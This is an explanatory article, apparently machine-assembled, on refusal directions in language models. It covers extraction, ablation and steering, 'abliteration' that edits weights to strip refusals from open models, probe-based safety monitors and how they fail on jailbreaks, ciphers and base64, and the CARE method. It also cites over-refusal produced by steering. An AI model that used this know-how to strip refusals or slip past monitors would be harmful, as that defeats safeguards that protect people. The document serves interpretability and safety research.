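# Limits of linear refusal directions on inputs unlike those used to find them

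## What is a refusal direction, and how is it found?

A refusal direction is a direction in a language model's activation space that governs whether the model declines a request. Removing it suppresses refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models, and most later work starts from their method.

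Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as help with malware or fraud. A refusal direction offers an easy way to work with this behaviour. Some researchers use it to detect harmful requests, others use it to make a model refuse more or less, and hobbyists use it to remove refusals from published models. Nearly all of them compute the direction from short written prompts, but the models also receive images, speech, tables, the output of software tools and documents of many thousands of words. How well the direction works on these inputs depends partly on how researchers found it and partly on what they want it to do.

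### Activations, the residual stream and the chat template

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which are networks with a few dozen layers. A transformer holds a vector of several thousand numbers at each token position. At the start, this vector encodes little more than the token itself. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. In each layer, attention blocks bring in information from earlier positions, and feed-forward blocks (MLPs) work on each position separately. The running vector that the layers update is called the residual stream, and its value at position $i$ and layer $l$ is an activation, written $x_i^{(l)}$. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

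A direction is a vector with the same number of entries as an activation. If $\hat r$ is a direction scaled to length 1, the dot product $\hat r^\top x$ is the projection, a single number that gives how far the activation $x$ extends along $\hat r$.

Before a chat model receives a request, software wraps the user's text in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that marks where the user's turn starts and ends and where the answer should begin. Two token positions matter for refusal. The last instruction token is the final token of the user's text. The final prompt token is the last of the template's closing tokens, which follow the user's text, and the model produces the first token of its answer from this position. Since the closing tokens are the same for every request, their activations can differ between requests only because of information the model has carried forward from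 earlier text.

Activations at these late positions vary along relatively few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured the effective number of dimensions at the template token between the prompt and the answer. It was between about 8 and 15 in four models. At positions inside the text, it exceeded 33 in the Qwen, Llama and OLMo models.

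### Computing the candidates

Arditi and colleagues took harmful instructions from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, three collections that other researchers had assembled to test whether chat models comply with dangerous requests. They took harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions such as a request for five books on machine learning. They used 128 prompts of each kind to compute directions and a validation set of another 32 of each kind to choose among them. HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, contributed only to the validation set. The contrasting prompts used to compute a direction are its extraction set.

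They ran the model on every prompt and recorded the activations at each layer and each closing token of the template. For every combination of layer and position they then averaged over the harmful prompts and over the harmless ones, and subtracted:

$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

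$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

The vector $r_i^{(l)}$ is the difference in means. Averaging cancels much of the variation between prompts within each set, so the subtraction leaves whatever differs consistently between the two sets. That may be harm, a readiness to refuse, or wording, and the calculation can't distinguish among them. Each combination of layer and closing token gives one candidate vector, so a model with 32 layers and five closing tokens yields 160 candidates.

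*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the April 2024 post that previewed the paper, credited earlier work that had already extracted directions from contrasting datasets and used them to change behaviour. The team's main contribution was to show that removing one direction defeats refusal in free-form answers across many models.

### Ablation and addition

Two interventions turn a candidate into an experiment. Ablation removes the component of the activations that lies along the direction:

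$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^\top x, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Arditi and colleagues applied this at every layer and every token position, so that the model could no longer represent anything along $\hat r$. Addition works the other way:

$$x_i^{(l)\prime} = x_i^{(l)} + r^{(l)}$$

They applied it at all positions, but only at the layer the direction came from. Because $\nu + r = \mu$, adding the full vector moves the average harmless activation to the average harmful one at the layer and position of extraction. Changing behaviour by adding a direction is called steering. Many later studies scale the vector by a tuned strength.

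The two operations are not exact opposites, because ablation sets the projection to zero, which may not be the typical value for harmless prompts. If harmless prompts had an average projection of 3 and harmful ones 10, ablation would move both groups to a value that neither normally takes. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, lists this offset among the known flaws of the original technique, and some later methods preserve the harmless average.

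### Choosing one direction by its effect

Separating the two sets of prompts was not enough for a candidate to win. Arditi and colleagues tried each one out on the validation prompts. As a quick measure of refusal they took the log-odds that the answer would open with a token typical of refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot". A candidate had to meet three conditions:

- adding it to harmless prompts had to push the model towards refusal;
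- ablating it on harmless prompts had to leave the next-token probabilities almost unchanged (a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions, below 0.1);
- it had to come from the first 80% of the layers.

Of the candidates that passed the filters, the one selected was the direction whose ablation lowered refusal on harmful prompts the most. Directions from layers close to the output were excluded to avoid a trivial solution, since ablating one might only block the word "I".

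Some papers that use the method skip this step. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) chooses the layer based on the gap in projection between refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. Ablating the resulting direction cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%, a large effect that still left more than a quarter of the refusals in place. The selection rule may not be the reason, since the models and prompts differ from those used in 2024. But a direction that separates prompts well may not control refusal, so its effect on behaviour has to be tested by intervening with it.

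### What the tests found

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For the main test, Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories including malware, fraud, disinformation and physical harm. They identified refusals by checking each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, to judge whether the content was unsafe. In Llama 3 8B, ablating the direction reduced the refusal rate from 95% to 1%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list five books on machine learning, on the grounds that machine learning can be used for malicious purposes.

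The second score matters because an answer may avoid every stock phrase and still contain nothing useful to an attacker. Young cites a comparison in which phrase matching agreed only weakly with human labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement), while the classifier WildGuard reached 0.61.

Refusal rates based on one answer per request can also miss harmful answers that a model gives only rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 313 harmful requests. The model's single most likely continuation was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A high refusal rate before ablation therefore indicates a strong tendency to refuse, and ablation raises the probability of harmful answers that the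 model already gives occasionally. Angell and colleagues also steered models with the refusal direction to bring out rare harmful answers, then reweighted the results to estimate how often the unsteered model would give them.

Arditi and colleagues presented their work as an existence proof and said that their extraction method relied on heuristics and was probably not the best one. They cautioned that the findings might not hold for untested models, especially larger or proprietary ones. They tested only one adversarial suffix, a string of odd-looking text that makes a model comply, on one model. They also made no claim about what the directions represent. The name "refusal direction" describes an effect, and their preview post allows that the underlying concept may be "harm", "danger" or something with no human name. Later researchers have argued for a separate harmfulness direction, which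 tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful, regardless of whether it refuses. Others have questioned whether refusal depends on a single direction. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that the refusals of reasoning models depended on their written reasoning as well as on the residual stream.

### Abliterated models

Ablation at run time requires control over the model's computation, but anyone who has the weights can make the change permanent. For each matrix $W$ that writes into the residual stream, which includes the embeddings and the output matrices of the attention and MLP blocks, one computes

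$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W$$

After the edit, the matrices' outputs have no component along $\hat r$. The edit needs no training and can be done with a few hundred prompts and one graphics processor. Practitioners call it abliteration and the resulting models abliterated. In a comment under the preview post, a supervisor of the project wrote that about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names.

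10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original "uncensored" models published there between January 2024 and March 2026, including those whose makers removed refusals by fine-tuning. Heretic, a tool released in late 2025, reduced abliteration to a single command and accounted for 54% of new uncensored models in the first quarter of 2026.

Removing the refusal direction works less consistently on recent models. Young compared five pairs of older and newer releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families, testing each edited model on 972 harmful prompts. After the edit, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older one's to 37 points above it. Better safety training is one possible explanation. Another is architecture, because a normalisation step in some newer designs lets part of the removed direction back into the residual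 stream.

### Directions as detectors

A refusal direction can be used to classify inputs as well as to change a model's behaviour. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a model's activations. A linear probe computes a score $s = w^\top x$ from an activation $x$ and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The refusal direction can serve as a probe by setting $w = \hat r$, though many researchers instead fit $w$ to labelled examples by logistic regression.

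The most common measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. If all harmful and harmless inputs of some new kind score two points higher, the AUROC within that kind stays the same, but a threshold fixed beforehand may now flag all of them.

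Recall at 1% false positives comes closer to how a monitor works in practice. It is the share of harmful inputs that score above a threshold set to flag one harmless input in a hundred. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), for example, sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of 10,000 benign prompts. Even at that rate, a service with a million harmless messages a day would have 10,000 false alarms a day.

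A high AUROC does not guarantee high recall at this threshold. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a recall of about 30% at 1% false positives, 0.95 to about 50%, and 0.99 to about 83%. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so researchers have to measure recall directly. They also have to state the false-positive rate they used, because it varies between studies. For example, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compares detectors at 5%.

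Plain accuracy is misleading when the test set contains only one class. A probe that flags every input scores 100% on a set of only harmful prompts, but that score doesn't measure false alarms. Tests of refusal have the same problem, which the title of *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes. A one-class result is useful only with the false-positive rate at the same threshold on harmless inputs of the same kind.

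### Detecting and steering are separate achievements

A probe can use any feature that correlates with harm, but steering needs a feature that later layers use, so the two can require different directions. For example, the means of two classes might differ by 1 along each of two axes, with activations that have a standard deviation of 10 along axis A and 1 along axis B. The difference in means weights both axes equally, so the noise along A limits its AUROC to about 0.56. The best linear detector gives A a hundredth of B's weight and reaches 0.76. If the model's later layers use A rather than B, steering along the better detector's direction will do very little.

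Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on a whole family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means, $\Sigma_W$ describes the scatter within the classes and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects for scatter, and a very large one gives back the difference in means. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, in three models. The best detectors had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering favoured directions nearer the difference in means in all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, the best detector moved the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did, at an equal side effect on neutral text. For sentiment it steered about as well, so the gap varies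 in size.

For refusal, too, a direction can separate prompts well but have little effect when ablated. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) fitted a direction at several layers of the language model inside Qwen2.5-Omni. At each layer, the projection separated harmful from benign prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.997. They then ablated one layer at a time and measured the refusal margin, the model's lean towards a refusing first token. The margin fell by 7.10 at layer 16 but only about 0.10 at layer 8, although the AUROCs gave no reason to prefer one layer to the other. Ablating layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01, so the early layers may still contribute something, but that range includes layer 15, which has a large effect of its own.

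Bosco and Srinivasan needed different directions to detect harm and to steer refusal in the same models. The detector's direction identified harm well, but amplifying it did not control refusal, so they steered with a difference in means. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), refitting a probe on a slightly different version of the activations halved its effect on refusal without changing its accuracy.

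An intervention can lower a model's refusal margin without making it give harmful answers. Foo and Lee lowered the margin by similar amounts in four audio models. This turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA. A claim that a direction "works" on a new kind of input should therefore specify whether the direction separates harmful from harmless inputs, shifts the first token or changes the whole answer, because each requires a separate test.

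### What the extraction set leaves out

Researchers still use the 2024 method, with much the same data. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) uses 256 harmful instructions from the same three collections and 256 instructions from Alpaca. In its experiments, ablation doubled the models' vulnerability to plain harmful requests in all twelve cases. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses 450 prompts from AdvBench and 450 from Alpaca, all as single-turn chats under one system prompt. Arditi and colleagues tested their directions on JailbreakBench requests, which are also short, written and direct, so the test set differed from the extraction set almost only in the particular requests.

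Inputs that differ systematically from the extraction set are out-of-distribution inputs. For a direction computed in this way they include much of what a deployed model receives:

- images, where the harmful content may be a photograph or text inside a picture;
- tables and other structured data, in which a request may sit in a single cell or field;
- tool outputs, such as web pages and search results, which enter the conversation without coming from the user;
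- long documents, where thousands of harmless tokens may separate a harmful passage from the final prompt token;
- disguised requests, including jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model answer what it would normally refuse), role-play and encoded text.

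## Why can a direction that works on one set of prompts fail on another?

A direction computed from short written prompts can fail on out-of-distribution inputs for at least four reasons:

- The direction may include a shortcut feature, which goes with harm in the extraction set but not in general. Blunt phrasing is an example.
- The new kind of input may add a constant offset to all activations, harmful or not. This is a baseline shift.
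- The model may represent harm in the new inputs along another direction, which is a different encoding.
- The model may not have recognised the harmful content at all. The signal is then missing, and no direction can reveal it.

These causes can occur together, but they have different symptoms and remedies. A toy model with two or three coordinates can show how they differ.

### Shortcut features

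Suppose that an activation has only two coordinates, one for harm and one for bluntness of style. In the extraction set the harmful prompts are blunt and average (1, 2), while the harmless ones are polite and average (0, 0). The difference in means is then $r = (1, 2)$, and scaled to length 1 it is

$$\hat r = (0.447,\ 0.894)$$

The harmful average scores 2.236 and the harmless average 0, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 1.118. On prompts like those in the extraction set this detector works well, although style supplies 1.789 of the 2.236 and harm only 0.447. It breaks down when style and harm come apart:

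| Prompt | Activation | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and blunt | (1, 2) | 2.236 | flagged |
| Harmless and polite | (0, 0) | 0 | passed |
| Harmful and polite | (1, 0) | 0.447 | missed |
| Harmless and blunt | (0, 2) | 1.789 | false alarm |

Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the harmless blunt prompt scores higher than the harmful polite one. On a test set with equal numbers of all four kinds of prompt, the accuracy is 50% and the AUROC is 0.75. On a test set with only harmless blunt and harmful polite prompts, both are zero.

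The make-up of the extraction set determines how much of the shortcut enters the direction. If harm adds a vector $a$ to the activation, bluntness adds $b$, and the blunt share is $p_1$ among harmful prompts and $p_0$ among harmless ones, the difference in means is

$$r = a + (p_1 - p_0)\,b$$

If the shares are equal, the second term is zero and the toy example gives the pure harm direction (1, 0). Real extraction sets are rarely matched this closely. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that only sounded harmful, which suggests that the probes had partly learned to detect wording.

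A direction contaminated in this way can still steer the model if its harm component is large enough, even when its style component is larger. Suppose that later layers produce a refusal whenever the harm coordinate exceeds 0.5 and do not use style. Adding $r$ to the harmless polite prompt moves it from (0, 0) to (1, 2), and the model refuses. Subtracting $r$ from the harmful polite prompt moves it from (1, 0) to (0, −2), and the model complies, even though the detector missed that prompt.

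Ablation depends more on the input than addition does, because it removes only the activation's existing component along the direction. It moves the harmful blunt prompt from (1, 2) to (0, 0), which ends the refusal, but it moves the harmful polite prompt only from (1, 0) to (0.8, −0.4), so the model still refuses. A shortcut can therefore make ablation fail on a new style of prompt while addition at full strength still works.

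### Baseline shifts

Suppose a new kind of input, perhaps images, adds 1.5 to every style value. Harmless inputs move to (0, 1.5) and score 1.342, which is above the threshold of 1.118. Harmful ones move to (1, 3.5) and score 3.578. The detector now flags everything, so its accuracy on a balanced test set drops to 50%. Its AUROC is still 1 because the ranking has not changed. Raising the threshold by 1.342 fully repairs the detector.

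With an offset of −1.5, harmful inputs would instead score 0.894, so the detector would miss all of them and give no false alarms. An offset at right angles to the direction, such as (2, −1), would not change any scores.

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier's threshold could fail on new prompts even though the classifier still mostly ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. They trained the classifier to detect harmful intent from the attention patterns of Llama 3.1 8B on plain prompts, and set its threshold on 500 safe prompts to allow 1% false positives. They then applied it to WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many written in the style of jailbreaks. The AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.85. At the old threshold, the classifier flagged only 0.2% of the harmless prompts and caught 3% of the harmful ones, while a threshold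 set on WildJailbreak would have caught 25%. This classifier uses attention rather than a direction in the residual stream, but a refusal-direction score they also tested lost even more from keeping its old threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* also reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another.

A baseline shift can also create a shortcut. If researchers pool two kinds of input and most of the harmful examples come from one kind, the offset between the kinds acts as $b$ in the formula above and becomes part of the direction.

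### Different encodings and missing signals

For the third cause, suppose the activations also have a third coordinate, and in some new kind of input the model represents harm only there. Harmful inputs average (0, 0, 1) and harmless ones (0, 0, 0). The old direction has no component along the third axis, so both groups score 0, no threshold can separate them, and the AUROC is 0.5. A direction fitted to the new inputs would be (0, 0, 1) and separate the two groups perfectly.

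The old direction might still partly affect behaviour. Adding it raises the first coordinate, and the model will refuse if later layers respond to that coordinate. But ablating it would not prevent a refusal triggered by the third coordinate. So a refusal caused by adding the direction does not show that the model uses the same direction for harm in the new inputs.

The encoding of harm can change only partly. If the direction of harm rotates by $\theta$, a fixed probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the class averages, which is 82% at 35 degrees. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found rotations of up to 35 degrees between a base model and two models derived from it, and the base model's probe ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as well on all three.

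Studies of other concepts have found evidence that encodings differ across tasks and formats. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These probes performed worse on new tasks, especially those with long answers, but linear probes trained separately on each task performed well, so the activations still encoded correctness, but in a different way. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports a similar effect for steering. Vectors chosen for their causal effect worked best when applied to the same format they were extracted from, such as open-ended questions in English. Vectors from another set of attention heads, chosen because they encoded a concept consistently across formats, worked better across question types and languages.

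When the signal is missing, harmful and harmless inputs have the same activations on every axis. This might happen with a request in a cipher that the model can't decode. The old direction gives an AUROC of 0.5 both in this case and when the model encodes the content differently, but fitting a new probe to the new inputs can help distinguish the two. If the new probe separates harmful from harmless inputs, the model encoded the content differently. If it doesn't, the signal is probably missing, though it could also be at another layer or token position, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

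The same ambiguity affects the results of Luo and colleagues, who rewrote both harmful and harmless prompts in base64 and two simple ciphers. Their classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, and every other score they tested, including the refusal-direction score, also failed on base64. They kept the classifiers fixed, so either cause could explain the result. They also showed that a shortcut can easily hide the failure. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89, but a simple measure of how evenly the characters were distributed separated the two classes almost perfectly without using a language model.

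### Prompt styles as environments

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), a method that targets two of the four causes, shortcut features and different encodings. CARE sorts the training examples into environments, groups that share a context such as a style, source or topic. For refusal, the two environments were direct requests and adversarial requests framed through role-play, hypotheticals or obfuscation, all taken from WildJailbreak.

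CARE fits a shared direction $w_0$ for all environments and a further direction $w_z$ for each environment $z$. It then removes from $w_z$ the part that lies along $w_0$. What remains, $w_z^\perp$, is the environment's residual, and it can't duplicate the shared direction because the two are at right angles. For an activation $x_i$ from environment $z_i$, with every direction scaled to length 1, CARE computes two scores:

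$$c_i = \hat w_0^\top x_i + \hat w_{z_i}^{\perp\top} x_i + b_c, \qquad s_i = \hat w_0^\top x_i + b_s$$

The combined score $c_i$ requires knowing which environment the input came from. The shared score $s_i$ does not, so it can also serve for new kinds of input. The biases $b_c$ and $b_s$ set the thresholds. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L = \lambda_{\text{joint}}\,\mathbb E_z[\ell(c_i, y_i)] + \lambda_{\text{env}}\,\mathbb E_z[\ell(\hat w_{z_i}^{\perp\top} x_i, y_i)] + \lambda_R\,\Omega_R$$

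where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and $\ell$ is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction. The first term trains the two directions together. The second keeps each residual informative by itself. The third is an optional penalty on a shared score that performs unevenly across environments. Karlekar and colleagues chose the weights on validation data with the same mix of prompts as the training data, so the choice could not draw on the shifted tests.

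The training data deliberately linked style to harm, with 95% of harmful prompts adversarial and 95% of harmless ones direct. This reverses the toy example, because the shortcut here is role-play instead of bluntness. Training used 500 prompts and testing used 150, with style and harm correlated as in training (matched), uncorrelated (balanced) or correlated the opposite way (reversed). A detector that responded only to style would be right 95%, 50% and 5% of the time, respectively.

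The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 20 runs. IRM and V-REx are established methods that use the environment labels to look for one direction that performs consistently across all environments.

| Method | Gemma-2B-it, matched | Gemma-2B-it, balanced | Gemma-2B-it, reversed | Qwen2.5-7B layer 10, matched | Qwen2.5-7B layer 10, reversed | Qwen2.5-7B layer 15, matched | Qwen2.5-7B layer 15, reversed |
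|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 94.7 | 69.3 | 44.0 | 95.3 | 24.0 | 94.0 | 22.7 |
| Logistic regression | 94.5 | 70.8 | 46.5 | 94.6 | 33.6 | 94.1 | 37.2 |
| IRM | 94.3 | 71.4 | 47.5 | 94.4 | 29.5 | 93.6 | 30.7 |
| V-REx | 94.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 | 94.6 | 33.2 | 94.0 | 40.8 |
| CARE, shared | 91.0 | 86.8 | 81.5 | 95.9 | 44.5 | 93.6 | 51.5 |
| CARE, combined | 96.7 | 70.4 | 43.4 | 95.8 | 42.0 | 94.2 | 47.3 |

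On Gemma, the difference in means fell well below chance when the correlation reversed, though not as far as a pure style detector would. The shared CARE direction scored 3.7 points lower than the difference in means on matched prompts and 37.5 points higher on reversed ones. The three tests mix the same kinds of prompt in different proportions, which allows a rough estimate of each method's accuracy on the prompts that broke the training pattern (direct harmful and adversarial harmless ones). The difference in means classified about 41% of these correctly, and the shared CARE direction about 81%.

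The results for Qwen were much weaker. By the same calculation, the shared direction was right on about 42% of the pattern-breaking prompts at layer 10 and 49% at layer 15, no better than guessing. The difference in means was right on only about 20%, so CARE removed part of the shortcut but left much of it.

Adding the residuals lowered Gemma's performance on the reversed test by 38 points, probably because the residuals learned the style shortcut. In training, 95% of adversarial prompts were harmful, so a residual that raised the score of every adversarial prompt would have seemed to work. The version selected for Gemma used only the first term of the loss, so its success can't be due to an invariance penalty or the second term.

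Karlekar and colleagues' tests of CARE on subject–verb agreement, where a direction has to distinguish singular from plural subjects, complicate this account. They randomly flipped increasing shares of the environment labels. With half flipped, the labels carried no information about the environment, yet the shared direction still reached 75% accuracy on the reversed test in Ministral-3B (78% with correct labels) and 88% in GPT-2 (84% with correct labels). The difference in means scored 6% in both models. Much of CARE's advantage on this task must therefore come from something other than the labels, perhaps from fixing the directions' length or training two directions at once. Karlekar and colleagues did not repeat this experiment for refusal.

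Across all tasks, which also included toxic statements about demographic groups, one of the two CARE scores was significantly more accurate than every other method in 28 of 30 comparisons. But all the models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters, and only two were used in the refusal tests. The inputs were all text and came in only two prompt styles. A 95% correlation is also an artificial stress test, and ordinary extraction sets may contain weaker shortcuts or several at once.

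### A direction can steer well and classify badly

Karlekar and colleagues also used each direction to steer. At every layer they removed the activation's component along the direction and then added a fixed amount, towards refusal for harmless prompts and towards compliance for harmful ones. They measured the effect with a likelihood ratio. For a harmful prompt, the original continuation is a standard refusal ("I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill your request.") and the counterfactual one is "Certainly! Here". For a harmless prompt the two change places. The measure is

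$$\text{GMLR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\overline{\log p}\,(\text{original}_i) - \overline{\log p}\,(\text{counterfactual}_i)\right]\right)$$

where each bar denotes an average over up to five tokens and $p$ is the probability after steering. A value below 1 means that the steered model favours the continuation opposite to the normal one. At 0.01, the original is a hundredth as likely per token as its rival.

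On Gemma's reversed test, the difference in means steered strongly, with a ratio of 0.044, although it classified only 44% of the prompts correctly. Logistic regression classified slightly better but steered far worse, with a ratio of 0.81. These results agree with the toy example and with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best directions for detecting truthfulness and sentiment differ from the best directions for steering them. The shared CARE direction steered more strongly than either, with a ratio of 0.010.

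Qwen was again harder to steer. On the reversed test at layer 10, the ratio was 3.45 for the difference in means, 9.10 for the shared CARE direction and 2.45 for the combined directions, so no method got the ratio below 1. At layer 15, the ratio for the combined directions was 0.76. Combined steering pushes along two perpendicular directions, each as strongly as the other methods push along one, so its total push is about 1.4 times as large. Sadeghi and Becker held the side effect on neutral text constant to rule out such an advantage, but Karlekar and colleagues did not.

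The likelihood ratio covers only the first few words, so they also generated whole answers and had GPT-4o mini judge whether each was a refusal. On the balanced test, the combined CARE directions made Gemma refuse 99% of direct harmless prompts, but made Qwen refuse only 14% at layer 10 and 20% at layer 15. The rates for harmful prompts are harder to interpret because the study gives no refusal rates without steering, and the judge counted any answer without a refusal as a success, even if it was off topic. For example, one steered response to a request for a novel about drug trafficking was a rambling ballad about a superhero.

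### The released refusal direction on WildGuard

For Gemma-2B-it, Karlekar and colleagues could also test the direction that Arditi and colleagues had published. They used 400 prompts from WildGuard, a safety benchmark not used in training. Half were harmful, and half were adversarial in style.

| Direction | Accuracy (%) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues' released direction | 50.0 | 0.016 |
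| Difference in means | 65.2 | 0.018 |
| V-REx | 66.5 | 0.631 |
| CARE, shared | 79.7 | 0.011 |
| CARE, combined | 64.7 | 0.010 |

The released direction classified no better than chance but steered slightly better than the new difference in means. On balanced WildJailbreak prompts, it made Gemma refuse 79% of direct harmless requests and all adversarial harmless ones. On Qwen, the shared CARE direction was again the best classifier on WildGuard, but by a smaller margin, with 64.7% at layer 10 and 67.9% at layer 15.

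The released direction may still contain information about harm, even though it scored 50.0%. A detector scores exactly 50% on a balanced set when all its scores fall on the same side of the threshold, which is set by the bias. This happened in the toy example of a baseline shift, where the AUROC was still 1. Karlekar and colleagues state that methods with one direction use "a fitted bias", but they don't say which data they fitted it on for the released direction, and they report no AUROC. The same direction scored 50.0%, 49.3% and 50.0% on the three WildJailbreak tests. A style shortcut would have made the accuracy change with the correlation, so a misplaced threshold is a plausible explanation. Another is that the direction came from a different layer or token than the activations it was tested on, since Arditi and colleagues searched several layers and closing tokens for their direction,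 while Karlekar and colleagues took their activations from the last token at one layer. An AUROC for the released direction would show whether the threshold caused the low accuracy.

### When one invariant direction discards real signal

If shortcuts were the only problem, the natural remedy would be a single direction that works equally well in every environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims for this by learning features for which the same predictor is optimal in every environment, and V-REx by penalising differences in loss between environments. Neither did much better than logistic regression in the refusal tests.

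According to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), IRM is justified when the relation between input and label is the same in every environment, even if the environments contain different inputs. A different encoding breaks that condition, because the same activation then indicates harm in one environment and not in another. Using IRM when the condition fails can give worse results than making no correction. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) describes a test with handwritten digits whose colour matched the label 90% and 80% of the time in two training environments but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training scored 27% on the test, and IRM, which enforced an invariance that did not fit the data, scored lower.

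A single direction can miss much of the information about harm when harm affects activations differently in different styles of prompt. Suppose that harm moves the activations of direct prompts by (1, 2) and those of role-play prompts by (1, −2), with random variation of standard deviation 1 on each axis. The only direction along which harm causes the same shift in both styles is (1, 0), and its AUROC is about 0.76 in each. A separate direction for each style would reach about 0.94. The second axis carries most of the information about harm, but a direction that has to work the same way in both styles can't use it, because the sign of the shift on that axis depends on the style.

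Karlekar and colleagues ran a larger version of this test. They added signals of known structure to real GPT-2 activations, which served as background noise, and tested on data with the correlation reversed. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Where the concept lies | Logistic regression | IRM | V-REx | CARE with V-REx penalty, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction only | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
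| Shared and environment-specific | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Environment-specific part opposes the shared one | 95.8 | 74.3 | 95.8 | 99.7 |
| Environment-specific only | 54.1 | 36.3 | 57.7 | 96.4 |

A single direction was enough when the environments shared most of the signal. When they did not, even the best direction performed close to chance, and IRM did worse than plain logistic regression. Swapping the residuals between environments barely changed accuracy in the first case but lowered it sharply in the last two. Trying the same swap on real prompts could show whether the residuals carry information about the concept.

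The combined score works only if each input's environment is identified. A kind of input absent from training has no residual, so detection depends on the shared direction alone. In the toxicity task, Karlekar and colleagues tested the directions on statements about five demographic groups left out of training. The shared CARE direction was the most accurate method in 11 of 15 comparisons.

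## Are harmfulness and refusal separate inside the model?

On Gemma's reversed test, the difference in means steered the model strongly but misclassified most prompts. A style shortcut can cause this. It could also happen if the direction encodes the decision to refuse, while the model represents harm along a different direction. In that case, a model could represent an unfamiliar request as harmful and still answer it, and a probe for harm could detect harmful requests that the refusal direction misses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case for this view. Later work supports much of it, though the separation varies with the model, the layer and the way researchers compute the directions.

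### Sorting the model's mistakes at two token positions

Arditi and colleagues took their directions from the closing tokens of the chat template. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused harmful instructions much less often when the prompt lacked these tokens. The decision to refuse therefore seems to form after the user's text has ended, at least in some cases. But the last instruction token already has access to the whole request, so Zhao and colleagues asked what changes between that token and the final prompt token.

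Ordinary data can't answer this, because a chat model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. They used the model's mistakes instead. They collected plain instructions, without any jailbreak wording, and sorted them into four groups:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction | correct | mistake |
| Harmless instruction | mistake (over-refusal) | correct |

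The two correct groups each formed a cluster of activations. For each mistake, they compared its similarity to the two clusters:

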